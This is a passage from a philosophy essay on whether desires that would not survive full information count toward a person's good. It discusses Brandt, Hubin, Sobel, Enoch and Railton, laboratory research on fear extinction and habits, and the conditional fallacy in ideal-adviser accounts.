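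These laboratory results are hard to extend to love. The review *Evaluative Conditioning* (2023) lists the relevance of such effects to everyday life among the most important open questions. Extinction in the laboratory means withholding whatever made the thing attractive, and nobody can do that to a woman's love for her mother while her mother is still good company. The man who took up the cello to please his mother still loves playing after her death, when her approval has stopped. This doesn't show that the original learning has lasted, because he has since heard himself improve and perhaps made friends in a quartet. We can't tell how much of his love comes from the original learning and how much depends on what he has found since. A preference for a brand name learned in the laboratory has had no time to gain other supports like these. They may make love sturdier, or they may make it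 more exposed to facts, since some of them are beliefs about the other person that could turn out to be false.

### Being told that it is over

Brandt's idealized self mostly learns by thinking, so it matters whether information alone can weaken learned desires as experience does. Psychologists have studied this question using learned fear since the 1930s. In a typical experiment, a mild electric shock repeatedly follows a picture or a tone until the participant reacts to the picture or tone alone. The experimenter then tells some participants that there will be no more shocks, often removing the electrode as well, and pauses the experiment for the others without telling them anything.

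*Instructed Extinction in Human Fear Conditioning* (Luck and Lipp, 2016) reviews these studies. It doesn't pool the effect sizes, but the pattern is fairly consistent. Telling people that the shocks are over reduces sweating, changes in heart rate and startle, either at once or by making them fade faster, but it doesn't change how unpleasant people find the picture. In Luck and Lipp's own experiments, which used photographs of neutral faces, participants who heard this stopped reacting physically to the face that had signaled the shocks but still disliked it. They probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the experimenters wanted, because other people who read a description of the procedure predicted the opposite result.

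Even bodily responses don't all disappear at the same time. In *Effects of verbal instructions and physical threat removal prior to extinction training* (2020), the news that there would be no more shocks immediately ended participants' conditioned skin responses, but their startle responses seemed to disappear only after some further experience without shocks.

Gast and De Houwer tested the same thing with liking. They told 70 students that one product would appear with pleasant photographs and another with unpleasant ones. Students who heard nothing further preferred the first product (d = 0.82), while those who also heard that the products would later appear alone hardly preferred it (d = 0.16). This is weak evidence that information reduces learned liking, because the students had never seen the photographs and the second announcement only cancelled the first. The reduction was also no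 longer significant among those who remembered all the instructions correctly.

Two further experiments, with 85 and 91 students, used nonsense words and a reaction-time test that is harder to fake than a rating. In one, the students actually saw the words paired with photographs. Across both experiments, the preference was 1.08 standard deviations when students were told nothing more and 0.80 when they were told that the pairings would stop, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only telling them that the pairings would be reversed clearly reduced the preference, to 0.39. Gast and De Houwer also describe earlier experiments by Lipp and colleagues in which announcing a change did not alter people's ratings, which shifted gradually once people experienced the change.

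Fear of a shock involves expecting one, and information can correct an expectation. This suggests that cognitive psychotherapy should work best on people like the man who assumes that all dogs are apt to bite, and less well on someone who expects nothing false of dogs but dislikes them because one bit him. Different information might still help the second person. Luck and Lipp mention another study in which they removed people's dislike with a cognitive intervention aimed at the dislike itself rather than at the expectation of a shock.

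None of this settles which responses ought to go. When the electrode is off, fear of the next shock is a mistake, whether or not it persists. In five of the eight studies that Luck and Lipp count, learned fear of pictures of snakes or spiders persisted after participants were told the shocks were over. Fear also tended to persist when the shocks had been very painful, in a series of experiments that a tenth of the participants refused to finish. If we judged these fears only by whether they survived the information, we would have to call them rational, though the participants were in no more danger than people who had seen pictures of flowers. The lingering dislike of a face is a harder case. We may think it unfair to the person in the photograph, but that is our own view about fairness, and the persistence of the dislike is no evidence for or against it.

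Religious faith would be even harder to test this way. A believer's attachment to her church may depend partly on claims about God or history, and evidence against those claims could affect it much as news about the electrode affects fear. But she might also lose the beliefs and still love the hymns. We can't learn from experiments with nonsense words how much of her attachment would remain, because people have no creed, congregation or decades of worship tied to a nonsense word.

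### Extinguished responses can come back

Even if a desire fades, it may come back. According to Luck and Lipp, laboratory research shows that an extinguished fear often returns after a delay (spontaneous recovery), in a different setting (renewal), or after a few unexpected shocks (reinstatement). They also cite an estimate that between one third and two thirds of patients successfully treated for anxiety relapse within eight years. Relapse can have many causes, but we would expect it if treatment left the original fear in place.

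This interpretation comes mainly from the psychologist Mark Bouton, who holds that extinction adds a new memory, that the picture or tone is now safe, rather than erasing what an animal or person learned before. The new memory depends heavily on the setting where it formed. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (2022) describes how he and his colleagues studied this in rats, using chambers with different floors, walls and smells. A rat might learn to fear a signal in one chamber, lose the fear in another, and become afraid again when it returned to the first. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* (2019), a review of research on fear, adds that the fear can also return in an entirely new setting. When it is unclear whether a place is safe, the older memory tends to determine the response.

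Most of this research concerns fear, but *Extinction and Renewal of Conditioned Sexual Responses* (2014) notes that researchers have also demonstrated renewal for responses that animals learned through food and drugs. Those responses are closer to desires than fear is.

This makes it difficult to say what it means for a desire to survive cognitive psychotherapy. The man who reaches for condensed milk when he is lonely might lose his craving after months in a therapist's office picturing empty tins, then feel it again in his parents' kitchen. Brandt could reply that the man should have done some of his picturing in the kitchen, since the information has to come at an appropriate time. That would help with the kitchen, but the man will also be lonely in places he has never been. If his craving would be absent in some places and present in others, Brandt needs to say which places determine whether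 it has survived.

Bouton's view also fits badly with Brandt's idea that people "clean up" their desires by attending to the facts. If extinction adds learning, the man who no longer craves condensed milk still has the old association, along with a newer one that suppresses it. His improved desires are as much a product of training as the craving was. They may well be better, since they restore his friendships, but we can't show this by claiming they are what remained once the effects of training were gone.

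How people learn that something has ended may affect what returns. Luck and Lipp describe an experiment by Sevenster and colleagues in which some participants were told that the shocks were over and others had to find out for themselves. After a reinstatement procedure, only those who had found out for themselves began to expect shocks again. Being told did not affect the return of bodily responses.

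### Working for a reward that has lost its value

Psychologists have a test that seems to bear on Hubin's tap woman. They check whether someone who has learned to do something for a reward keeps doing it when the reward is no longer worth having. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that rats with moderate training press a lever for food less often once that food has made them ill. Rats with a lot of training keep pressing, which researchers call a habit.

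In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported the same result in people. Their 31 participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, for either one day or three, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group carried on (an effect size of 0.78). De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce habits through longer training, with at least 24 people in each group, and failed every time. Two attempts repeated Tricomi's task. In another, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists, and the experimenter then disconnected one of the electrodes. Pool, Gera and colleagues, in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression*, repeated Tricomi's comparison in several laboratories, and longer training again made no difference.

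But Pool and colleagues noticed that most participants in both groups kept pressing for the snack they were supposed to be tired of, and suggested that one day of training might be enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They had 107 students earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money, then announced that gold would now cost them money. Three days of training produced no more habit than one, and most participants adjusted. Those who kept pressing for gold tended to be those who had misunderstood the announcement. Similarly, the researchers found that the people in Pool and colleagues' data who kept pressing tended to be those who had not tired of the snack.

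These failures don't show that people have no habits. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) found that the other standard test also fails to detect habits, so the tests may be at fault. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point to experiments in which people fell back on a trained response when they had to answer very quickly, but not when they had time to prepare. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) reports that the standard methods can disagree even under time pressure. Researchers also haven't agreed on how much training makes a habit.

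People who have time to think, and who understand that a reward has become worthless, mostly stop working for it, which is encouraging for Brandt. But the students wanted gold only for the money it brought them, just as Hubin's investor wanted her shares only for the money, and nobody doubted that information could remove such a desire. We wouldn't have learned much about the tap woman from a clear demonstration of habit either, because a habit in this sense is a response that a situation triggers whether or not the person wants the result, and she does want to turn the tap.

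A vocation is even less like pressing a key for gold. Experimenters can make the gold worthless without changing the key, but they can't separate a cellist's playing from the music he values. They could take away his fee and his audience, but if he kept playing, the devaluation test would classify him with the overtrained rats, even though he might be doing what he most wanted to do.

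## Why should it matter whether a desire survives full information?

Suppose the cellist would lose his love of playing if he fully took in the facts about his life. He hasn't taken them in and never will, and tonight he wants to play. On Brandt's account, his love of playing does not help determine what is good for him, and on Sidgwick's it may not either. This needs justification, because we have only predicted how he would change. He might also lose interest in the cello if he had a high fever or joined the navy, and nobody would discount his love of playing for that reason.

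The natural reason to care whether a desire survives full information is that information corrects mistakes. Hubin agrees that it does so for an investor who wants shares in Megamotors, unaware that they will lose money. But Hubin thinks the reason she ought not to buy them is that she wants to make money and they will lose it, not that her desire for them wouldn't survive the facts. That reason would count against buying them even if, through some quirk, she still wanted them after learning the facts.

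Hubin adds that a friend who advises her takes her aims as they are and corrects only her beliefs. It would be perverse to recommend Megamotors because she thinks it is a good investment. But the friend doesn't have to work out which of her aims would survive full information.

### Tripe, skydiving and a lover's thoughts

Hubin then considers desires that don't depend on any other desire but that information would still remove. A man wants tripe for dinner, but he wouldn't if he repeatedly and vividly pictured where tripe comes from. A woman wants to spend her life with someone, but she couldn't go on wanting this if she knew every thought he had ever had. She knows she will never find out. In Hubin's view, the man still has a reason to eat tripe tonight and the woman has no reason to leave. Information might remove these desires only because the man is squeamish and the woman is insecure.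 Hubin sees no reason to expect that it would remove the man's squeamishness instead of his appetite, though we may hope so.

Allan Gibbard used a related case against Brandt in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). Vividly picturing people's innards might put someone off eating, although his appetite is harmless and he has made no mistake about his food. In one way this is a bigger problem for Brandt than the tripe case, because tripe is a cow's stomach, whereas human innards have nothing to do with what this person is eating.

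Brandt tried to exclude irrelevant facts. According to Hubin, he counted information as relevant to a desire only if it wouldn't affect every desire in the same way, and only if its effect depended on its content. This excludes news so horrible that it would put people off everything. But Hubin points out that vividly dwelling on Nazi atrocities might, because of their content, weaken his desire for dinner while strengthening his desire to oppose fascism. Facts about the atrocities would therefore count as relevant to his desire for dinner. The facts about innards in Gibbard's example also meet Brandt's conditions, since thinking about them might spoil a man's appetite without affecting his wish to finish the crossword. Brandt could require that the facts concern the thing desired, which would exclude the atrocities and the innards but not the tripe or the lover's thoughts.

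Brandt has a better reply about the tripe if the question is about well-being. Hubin's subject is reasons for action, and a person can have a reason to do something that does her no good. The man presumably also wants to enjoy his dinner, and that desire would survive however many pictures of cows he saw. Brandt can therefore say that the tripe is good for him as a means to enjoyment. This reply is hard to square with Brandt's account of fully rational action, since a man who had all those pictures in mind would probably not eat the tripe. But it avoids the conclusion that a pleasant dinner did him no good.

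The reply works much less well for the woman. She wants a life with this particular man, not just a source of enjoyment that someone equally pleasant could replace. If only her general desire for enjoyment has authority, then living with him is good for her only in the way the tripe is good for the diner. The cellist's love of playing would likewise have no authority of its own.

Hubin also denies that a person has a reason to pursue something merely because information would make her want it. Suppose a woman has never wanted to skydive, but would want to if she learned how much pleasure it would give her. Hubin says she already has a reason to skydive, because she wants pleasure and skydiving would provide it.

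To show that the imagined new desire contributes nothing, he describes someone who wants a certain result and could get it, without giving anything up, by doing a certain thing. Because of an oddity in her brain, vividly appreciating this would not make her want to do it. We might imagine that she has a stiff neck that a simple stretch would cure. She plainly has a reason to stretch, although Brandt's procedure would never give her the desire to. Conversely, picturing where tripe comes from might make the diner positively want not to eat it, but it is hard to believe that he has a reason to act on an aversion he doesn't have tonight.

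A harder case for Hubin appears among the comments on *Ideal Decisions* (2005), a blog post about Railton's view. A commenter imagines a slave whose masters have forbidden him to read. If he knew what sort of knowledge books contain, he might want knowledge for its own sake, although he doesn't now. Many people would say that learning to read would be good for him now, and not only because it might help him escape. Hubin doesn't quite exclude this. He says that before we grant authority to a new intrinsic desire, we need to know how the information produced it. The slave would want knowledge because he had learned what having some is like, which is a much more respectable source of a desire than the diner's disgust. But then we are impressed by how the desire arises, and under Brandt's definition, all that matters is whether the desire would survive his procedure or result from it.

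### Different pictures of the same facts

In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), David Velleman disputed our assumption so far that the facts would have a definite effect on each desire. He argued that facts can affect what we want only if we represent them in some way, and that we can represent the same facts in different ways that move us differently. So there is no single answer to what a person would want if she represented all the relevant facts to herself.

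A patient deciding whether to have an operation might think that nine out of ten people survive it or that one in ten dies. She might study a diagram of the incision or watch a film of it. All of these could be accurate, but she might want the operation after some and not after others. Brandt's requirement of "ideally vivid" representation would favor the film over the diagram, but it wouldn't help her choose between a film of the surgeon at work and a film of a former patient dancing at his daughter's wedding.

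Brandt could require her to see both the wedding and the surgery. But Hubin notes that the verdict might then depend on the order in which the facts were presented, and that it would lose much of its significance if it did. She might want the operation only if she watched the wedding last. Brandt could also call a desire rational only if it would survive every accurate way of picturing the facts, in every order, but few desires would pass that test. If surviving just one of them were enough, nearly every desire would pass. He could accept that many desires are neither clearly rational nor clearly irrational, and for some purposes this would do little harm, since "bald" is vague too. But the unclear cases would probably include much of what people care about most, because children, marriages and vocations all have many sides, and people can dwell on any of them.

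Hubin makes a similar point with a deliberately outlandish example. Vivid awareness of all the facts relevant to a desire might put the brain into an electrochemical state that caused bizarre, unrelated desires or destroyed the capacity to desire anything. The person would then lose the original desire, but we would not learn whether anything was wrong with it. Brandt would presumably exclude such effects as malfunctions. To do so in a principled way, he would need an account of how desires ought to respond to facts, but his definition was supposed to work without one.

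### Would it survive, or should it?

Hubin thinks it matters whether a desire should survive the facts, and Brandt tells us only whether it would. "Should" is easy to understand in the investor's case, because he wants the shares only for the money. But the cellist wants to play for its own sake, so his desire can't go wrong by failing to serve some further end. We would need another standard to condemn it, and Hubin examines two candidates.

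Richard Norman thought that some desires are unintelligible and therefore give no reason to act. He borrowed an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which someone wants a saucer of mud and can't say what is desirable about it. Hubin imagines a woman named Scarlet who wants to keep such a saucer with her always. If she explained that the mud came from her family's land and reminded her of it, we would understand. If she had no explanation, she would baffle us, but Hubin thinks she would still have a reason to keep the mud. Perhaps Norman meant only that no further reason supports her desire. That is also true of the desire to avoid pain, which seems different mainly because nearly everyone has it.

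Derek Parfit argued that a desire can be irrational because it is arbitrary. He imagined a man who cares about his future normally, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday, though when Tuesday comes he will mind the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit called this preference irrational because the fact that it will be Tuesday is no reason to prefer the worse pain. Hubin replies that something can be arbitrary from one point of view and not from another. Whether a pain is mine or yours may be morally arbitrary, but it isn't arbitrary when I am looking after my own interests. Parfit would have to show that reason requires the man to adopt a point of view that gives Tuesdays no special status.

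Many readers will find this hard to accept, because the man is going to suffer terribly. But we can agree that he is making a dreadful choice for himself without deciding whether his indifference is irrational. On Tuesday he will desperately want the agony to stop, and a theory that counts the desires he actually has at each time can count that desire. Neither standard would discount learned desires the way Brandt's test does. The cellist can say a good deal about what he loves in playing, and a woman's affection for her mother isn't arbitrary. Only the woman who loves turning taps comes close to the case of Scarlet and her mud.

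Brandt spent a chapter on why anyone should care which desires are rational. Hubin reports that he gave two reasons. People prefer to have rational desires because having irrational ones involves a kind of dissonance, and irrational desires tend to have bad consequences. Hubin agrees that most of us have reason to want rational desires. But these reasons depend on what we already want, and Brandt conceded that his argument would fail with someone "uninterested in happiness or avoiding dissonance".

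Brandt's reasons are also reasons for getting rid of a desire, not for giving it no weight while we still have it. Hubin's example is a desire to watch the late show every night. If it interfered with things that mattered more to you, you might do well to lose it, but until you did, it would still count in favor of watching. Hubin allows in a note that a fleeting desire with no support from a person's values may give her no reason. The cellist's love of playing isn't fleeting, doesn't interfere with things that matter more to him, and causes him no dissonance, so neither of Brandt's reasons gives him cause to want to be rid of it.

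### Enoch's watch

Perhaps fully informed people would drop certain desires because they would see that what they wanted wasn't worth wanting. That would explain why surviving full information should matter, but it raises a serious problem for a desire account. *Ideal Decisions* explains the problem by adapting a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. We can ask whether something is good for me because my idealized self would choose it, or whether he would choose it because it is good for me. The post favors the second answer. On that view, my real reason is whatever led my idealized self to choose as he did, and he is useful mainly because he doesn't make my mistakes.

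David Enoch made this into a general challenge in *Why Idealize?* (2005). If you want to know the time, it makes sense to charge your watch's battery and have the mechanism cleaned, because the correct time doesn't depend on what your watch shows. But suppose the time were whatever your watch showed. Then, Enoch writes in a passage that Sobel quotes, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading", and you would no longer have this reason to clean the watch.

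Desire theorists think our desires are like the second watch, in that they make things good for us rather than detect what is already good. Enoch asks why, in that case, these theorists want to improve the desires. A theory based on actual desires has a natural rationale but implausible implications about polluted rivers and allergies. Idealizing the desires avoids these implications, but he sees no other reason for a desire theorist to do it. He considers four possible rationales, which Sobel summarizes.

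1. **Better tracking.** We might idealize desires for the same reason that we clean watches. But this assumes that there are facts about our good for the desires to track, and desire theorists deny that there are any such independent facts.
2. **The right verdicts.** We might idealize because doing so gives the right answers about what is good for people. Enoch grants for the sake of argument that it does, but says that many different theories could in principle be made to give those answers, so a theory needs something else in its favor.
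3. **Ordinary practice.** David Lewis observed that when we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully. Enoch agrees, but thinks we do so because we ordinarily assume, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value and that imagination helps us find them.
4. **Reform.** A desire theorist might admit that our ordinary thinking about value is confused and propose an improved concept that keeps most of what we need. Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't undermine idealization of this kind.

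The concession matters because, as Sobel points out, prominent defenders of idealized desires, including Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Williams, have usually presented their accounts as reforms. So Enoch's challenge largely doesn't apply to Brandt, who openly proposed to replace "good" with "rationally desired". But Brandt's critics can propose a more modest reform, which would correct people's beliefs about what they want and leave their intrinsic desires alone. Enoch's concession gives no reason to prefer Brandt's reform to this one.

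Sobel doubts that defenders of idealization were only looking for a procedure that would give the answers they already believed. Critics often complain that nobody could know much about what a fully informed person would want, so idealization would be an odd choice for anyone who wanted to rig the results. He also thinks Enoch should explain why so many good philosophers have converged on informed desires, which still have defenders, including Fumagalli in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*. Sobel is probably right about motives, but some rigging would be possible, because we can predict some of what a fully informed person would want. We know, for example, that he would refuse a cherry pie he is allergic to, and cases like that have done much to make idealization attractive.

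### Must desire theorists start from actual desires?

Part of Enoch's case depends on the idea that desire theorists should start with actual desires and need a special justification for departing from them. He says that the thought behind Williams's theory, like the one behind Railton's, concerns people as they actually are. Williams's thought was that a person's reasons must be able to explain what she does. Enoch suspects that nobody would have idealized if actual desires had given the right answers.

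Sobel replies that this misreads both philosophers. Williams wanted to allow that people sometimes have reasons that don't motivate them, so he could only have required that a reason be able to motivate someone, for instance if she deliberated well. On alienation, Sobel gives the example of a visitor to a strange town, who would usually ask locals which restaurants are good. He says she would be "genuinely weird" if she refused to ask because the desires she would form after hearing the answer struck her as threateningly alien.

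He also presses Enoch on which actual desires would count. Hubin counts only intrinsic desires, and Robert Noggle gives priority to desires with which a person identifies. Enoch asks them to justify these restrictions, just as he asks others to justify idealizing. Enoch's own starting point therefore seems to include every desire, even the wish for Megamotors shares and a craving that an addict wishes she didn't have. The only advantage claimed for this starting point is that it doesn't alienate a person from her own good, and it loses that advantage if it defers to desires from which she is herself alienated.

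This is an effective reply to the claim that actual desires are the only natural starting point. Enoch answers in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, which again begins from the observation that philosophers who explain normative facts by our responses rarely count all of our actual responses. Sobel would agree, but he thinks Enoch overlooked a good reason for excluding some.

### The ice-cream test

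Sobel thinks information matters because it shows us what an option is really like. He illustrates this with a careful test of which flavor of ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavors, make sure she is about equally hungry each time, vary the order, and run the test double-blind so that nobody steers her towards a particular answer. Even if the best flavor for her depends only on what she likes, it still makes sense to improve the conditions in which she tastes them.

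The improvements do help her get right what each flavor tastes like, which isn't a fact about value. Sobel argues that idealization likewise gives people an accurate sense of what their options would be like to live through. Sidgwick had asked for a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". Someone who wants a thing because she misunderstands it wants it, in a sense, only as she falsely imagines it. Sobel thinks this is what people mean when they get something and say they didn't really want it. It therefore seems to him natural, and not ad hoc, to develop the idea that our desires determine our good by giving authority to desires that are "more genuinely for their object".

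Sobel mentions another possible rationale, in the spirit of Hume. The role of reason is to discover what is true, so reason has influenced a desire as much as it can if the person formed that desire with complete and accurate information. Sobel sets this rationale aside because it doesn't explain why Williams and Lewis asked for less than full information. They asked for less because a person can know what an option would be like without knowing every truth, and presumably not because they thought more true beliefs would make someone less rational.

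The ice-cream test seems to answer Enoch, because it gives a desire theorist a reason to prefer informed desires without assuming that something else has already settled what is good for us. It doesn't follow that the test supports removing learned desires. A referee suggested to Sobel that the taster may all along have wanted a flavor she would enjoy, in which case the information only helps her find the means to an end she already has. Similarly, Hubin's later work treats someone's disappointment at getting what she thought she wanted as a sign that she never had an intrinsic desire for it. Sobel admits that this makes the appeal to actual desires "much more palatable", but he notes that Enoch can't use it, since Enoch thinks a preference for intrinsic desires needs defending too. Anyone else can still ask whether information should ever do more than help people find the means to ends they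 already have.

The woman who loves turning taps is a good test because she could have a perfect forecast. She knows exactly how the handle will feel and that no water will come out, and she wants to turn it anyway, so her desire is for turning the tap as it really is. Suppose she pictures the dry tap every day and stops caring on the fiftieth. Her forecast was no more accurate that day than on the second, so Sobel's rationale gives us no ground for saying that she never really wanted to turn it. Some repetition may improve the forecast of a smoker who has never properly imagined his diagnosis, but only until he has the facts clearly in view.

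Careful testers would regard a procedure like Brandt's as a source of error. If they gave a woman four hundred spoonfuls of chocolate ice cream and she came to loathe it, they would conclude that they had ruined her palate, not that she had never liked chocolate, and they would discard the later results. They also vary the order of the flavors so that they measure her response to the flavor and not to the procedure. Hubin's worry about the order in which someone considers the facts concerns the same kind of interference.

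The rationale also doesn't cover facts about where a desire came from. The cellist first played to please his mother, which explains how he came to love playing but not what playing is like. The same goes for a woman who reminds herself that her mother once supplied warmth and food. If she has a distorted picture of her mother, Sobel can ask her to correct it, but he gives her no reason to dwell on the history of her affection until it cools.

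The tripe is more troublesome, because its origin is a fact about the tripe itself. Whether that origin matters depends on what Sobel means by what an option "would be like". If he means how the dinner will seem to the man who eats it, we can leave out the cow, since the man won't be thinking about it. But Sobel wants an accurate understanding "phenomenological and otherwise", and there is good reason to include more than how things feel. If a wife despises her husband and hides it perfectly until he dies, a forecast of how the marriage will feel to him would leave out her contempt, which most people think makes his life worse. Once we include facts that a person will never notice, it is hard to exclude the lover's secret thoughts or the fact that tripe is a cow's stomach.

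At least in the cases of the husband and the diner, we can avoid the problem by using the facts only to correct our beliefs about whether people have what they want. The husband wants his wife to love him, and she doesn't, so he isn't getting what he wants, whether or not he would still want her love if he knew the truth. The diner wants tripe and gets it, and the facts about the cow don't change that.

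Sobel's rationale would still remove some desires. If the man who turns to condensed milk when he is lonely half expects it to comfort him, an accurate sense of what finishing the tin is like might end his craving. A vivid forecast of other lives might also lead the cellist to prefer one of them. He would then at least be comparing the options as they are, though Sobel himself had argued in 1994 that it is hard to see how one person could have accurate forecasts of them all.

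Acquired tastes fall in between. Someone who hates her first olive and loves her tenth has learned something about olives, but she has also changed. Sobel would love pineapple at the first mouthful, so it seems fair to say it suited him all along. We could say either that the olive eater discovered a taste or that she developed one, and it may not matter which.

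## What is the conditional fallacy, and does the advice version avoid it?

Becoming fully informed removes the ignorance that makes learning worthwhile, so a fully informed person doesn't want to learn anything. If A's good were whatever her fully informed self, A+, wants for A+, learning could never be good in itself for A, however curious she was. Sobel raised this problem for Sidgwick's formula in a 2001 paper, which Robertson (2003) answers in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*. It differs from Enoch's problem because it arises even if we are sure that A+ is worth listening to.

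Robert Shope had described the general mistake in 1978, in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*. Philosophers often analyze a fact by saying what would happen in some imagined situation:

*p if and only if, were C so, q would be so.*

An analysis of this kind can fail when p or q would change if C were the case. It is safe to say that a lump of sugar is soluble if and only if it would dissolve if placed in water, because getting wet isn't what makes sugar soluble. But the same approach fails for some colored things. In *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy*, Suikkanen discusses a shy chameleon that sits green and unobserved on a leaf but blushes red whenever anyone looks at it. If being red meant looking red to normal observers in good light, the green chameleon would already be red, since it would look red if people looked at it.

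In the case of learning, p is that learning would be good for A, C is that she is fully informed, and q is that she wants to learn. If C were true, q would be false, but so would p, since learning would do nothing for someone who knew everything. The conditional is true of A+, and the mistake is to treat it as true of A. We could try to avoid this mistake by saying that A+ still wants to *have* her knowledge, so knowledge is good for A too. That may be right, but it leaves out the pleasure of finding things out, which A can still have and A+ can't.

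Some philosophers have tried to rewrite the schema. Suikkanen mentions Crispin Wright's proposal to say only that *if* C is so, then p is true if and only if q is. We would then no longer have to call the unobserved chameleon red, though we couldn't call it green either. But nobody is fully informed, so a theory of well-being that used this proposal would imply nothing about anyone's good. The usual repair for well-being is instead to ask what A+ wants for A.

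### From example to advice

Michael Smith argued for this repair with a case he adapted from Gary Watson. After a humiliating loss at squash, a woman wants to smash her racquet into her opponent's face. If she were fully rational, she would want to walk over and shake hands. But if she walks over in her present state, she will hit her opponent. *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert 2016) explains that a fully rational version of the player would know this and want her to leave the court and calm down.

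Smith called the two ways of consulting the rational player the "example" and "advice" models. Southwood, in *Contractualism for Us As We Are*, states them as formulas about what A ought to do. The corresponding formulas for well-being are:

- **Example version:** something is good for A if and only if A+ would want it for A+.
- **Advice version:** something is good for A if and only if A+ would want it for A, in A's actual situation.

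Smith was writing about reasons for action, and the squash case fits that subject better than it fits well-being. A calm handshake might well be good for the player, but she can't manage one tonight, so telling her to try would be bad advice.

Railton's 1986 formula was already a form of the advice version. It is based on what A+, the fully informed version of A, would want A to want or seek if A+ were in A's place. Railton explains in a footnote that A+ presumably wants no more information for himself, but might still want to want more if he were in the place of A, who has less.

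In the same footnote, Railton admits that A+ may be psychologically unable to set his own desires aside when he thinks about A's position. He calls this a "measurement problem" and points out that asking people about their preferences also tends to change the preferences they express, yet we don't conclude that they have none. The comparison suits his view that the wishes of A+ only reflect the facts that make things good for A. But we can correct a faulty thermometer because we know something about temperature apart from its readings. To correct A+ similarly, Railton would need another way to learn the facts that make things good for A.

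He suggests in a later footnote that a general theory of how beliefs and desires vary together might let us do without the imaginary A+. But the disturbance would remain, because the theory would still predict what A would want if his beliefs were very different, and some of those desires would be side effects of the difference in beliefs.

### A food to taste once

The advice version avoids the fallacy in many cases. Sobel calls a reason "fragile" if A has it but A+ lacks it. He imagines a food that people are glad to have tasted once but never want to taste again. A+ has already tasted it, so she doesn't want any for herself. The example version therefore implies that tasting it would do A no good. On the advice version, A+ can want A to try it.

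Sobel used the example of this food to argue against Williams's requirement that a reason be able to motivate the person who has it. He argued that considering the taste itself could never motivate anyone, informed or not, to try the food. He added that A's reason might be "superfragile", meaning nobody could have it and be motivated by it at the same time.

Robertson replies that A's reason is the fact that the food has this unusual taste and she has never tried it, not the taste itself, and that she could act on that reason as soon as somebody told her. Robertson adds that superfragile reasons wouldn't refute Williams even if they existed. Williams says that if A has a reason, it can motivate her (P → ◇Q), while Sobel says that she can't both have the reason and be motivated by it (¬◇(P ∧ Q)). Both claims can be true, as in the case of a carpenter who used one nail in a table. Many people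 would say that she could have used another nail in the same place, although she couldn't have used both there.

Robertson's reply to Harry Frankfurt helps the advice version because it shows that A can want what A+ recommends without sharing A+'s experience. Frankfurt suggested to her that perhaps only someone who has raised a child can see that doing so is valuable. Robertson is sympathetic but doubts that this is strictly true, because a childless woman can at least believe her friends when they tell her it is valuable, even if she can't yet imagine what they mean.

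Robertson also has a case that does seem to count against Williams. Emma's brain prevents her from deliberating soundly about anything. A pill would cure her, but it causes extreme and eternal pain to anyone who can deliberate soundly in even a single case. Emma seems to have a reason to take the pill, yet a version of her who deliberated soundly wouldn't be motivated to take it. Williams required much less than full information, so even a modest improvement in the agent can produce the fallacy. The advice version handles this case correctly, because an adviser could want Emma to take the pill without wanting to take it herself.

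The adviser must not actually talk to A, however. Kate Manne has defended the view that A has a reason to do something only if she would be somewhat motivated to do it after an ideal adviser had reasoned with her. *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy* (Hyun 2015) describes Ms. Introvert, who is lonely and has good reason to call an old friend who is in town. Any conversation exhausts her for weeks, so after talking to the adviser she would no longer want to call. Manne suggests considering shorter conversations, which helps with some cases, but even the shortest is too much for Ms. Introvert. Railton and Smith avoid this problem because their A+ only has wishes about A and never contacts her.

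### Death before decline

Railton's second step creates its own difficulty. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) describes a man who wants above all never to lose mental capacity, and would rather die than do so. Full information needn't remove this desire, so A+ may have it too. If A+ were to find himself in A's condition, it would be a catastrophic decline for him, and he would want to die. Railton's formula then implies that death is good for A, even though A is as clever as he has ever been.

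The post offers two fixes, which it credits largely to the philosopher Liz Harman. One is to keep the content of A's desire fixed when he becomes A+. A wants not to fall below the level that A has reached, so A+ should want that too, rather than wanting not to fall below his own much higher level. The other is to ask A+ what he wants on the supposition that he is, and always has been, in A's condition. This avoids the decline involved in asking what he would want if he were to become like A.

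Either fix seems to work for this man. Smith's form of the advice version may not need one, since his A+ considers A from outside and can see that A has lost nothing. A reader of the post objected to the second fix that being in A's condition includes not being A+, so it is unclear what A+ can still use. The post's reply is that A+ can use everything he knows except the fact that he knows it. For example, he might think that some subject is fascinating and that, supposing he had never heard of it, he ought to take a course in it.

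Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, argues that an ideal adviser would know too much to deliberate at all. His argument, slightly simplified, is this:

1. If someone is already certain of what she will do, on evidence other than her own deliberation, she can't rationally deliberate about whether to do it.
2. A perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about something.
3. An omniscient agent is already certain, on such evidence, of everything she will do.
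4. So there can't be a perfectly rational, omniscient agent.

Baker thinks it doesn't help that A+ is considering A's life and not her own. To advise A on every possible choice, A+ would have to know what A would do in every situation, including what A would do if she became ideal. But A+ is A made ideal, so she would again know her own future actions. She also can't put this knowledge aside. A teacher can ignore her students' taste in music when grading because it is irrelevant to the grade. But if the choices of a fully informed agent determine what counts as a reason, we can't say beforehand that some of her information is irrelevant.

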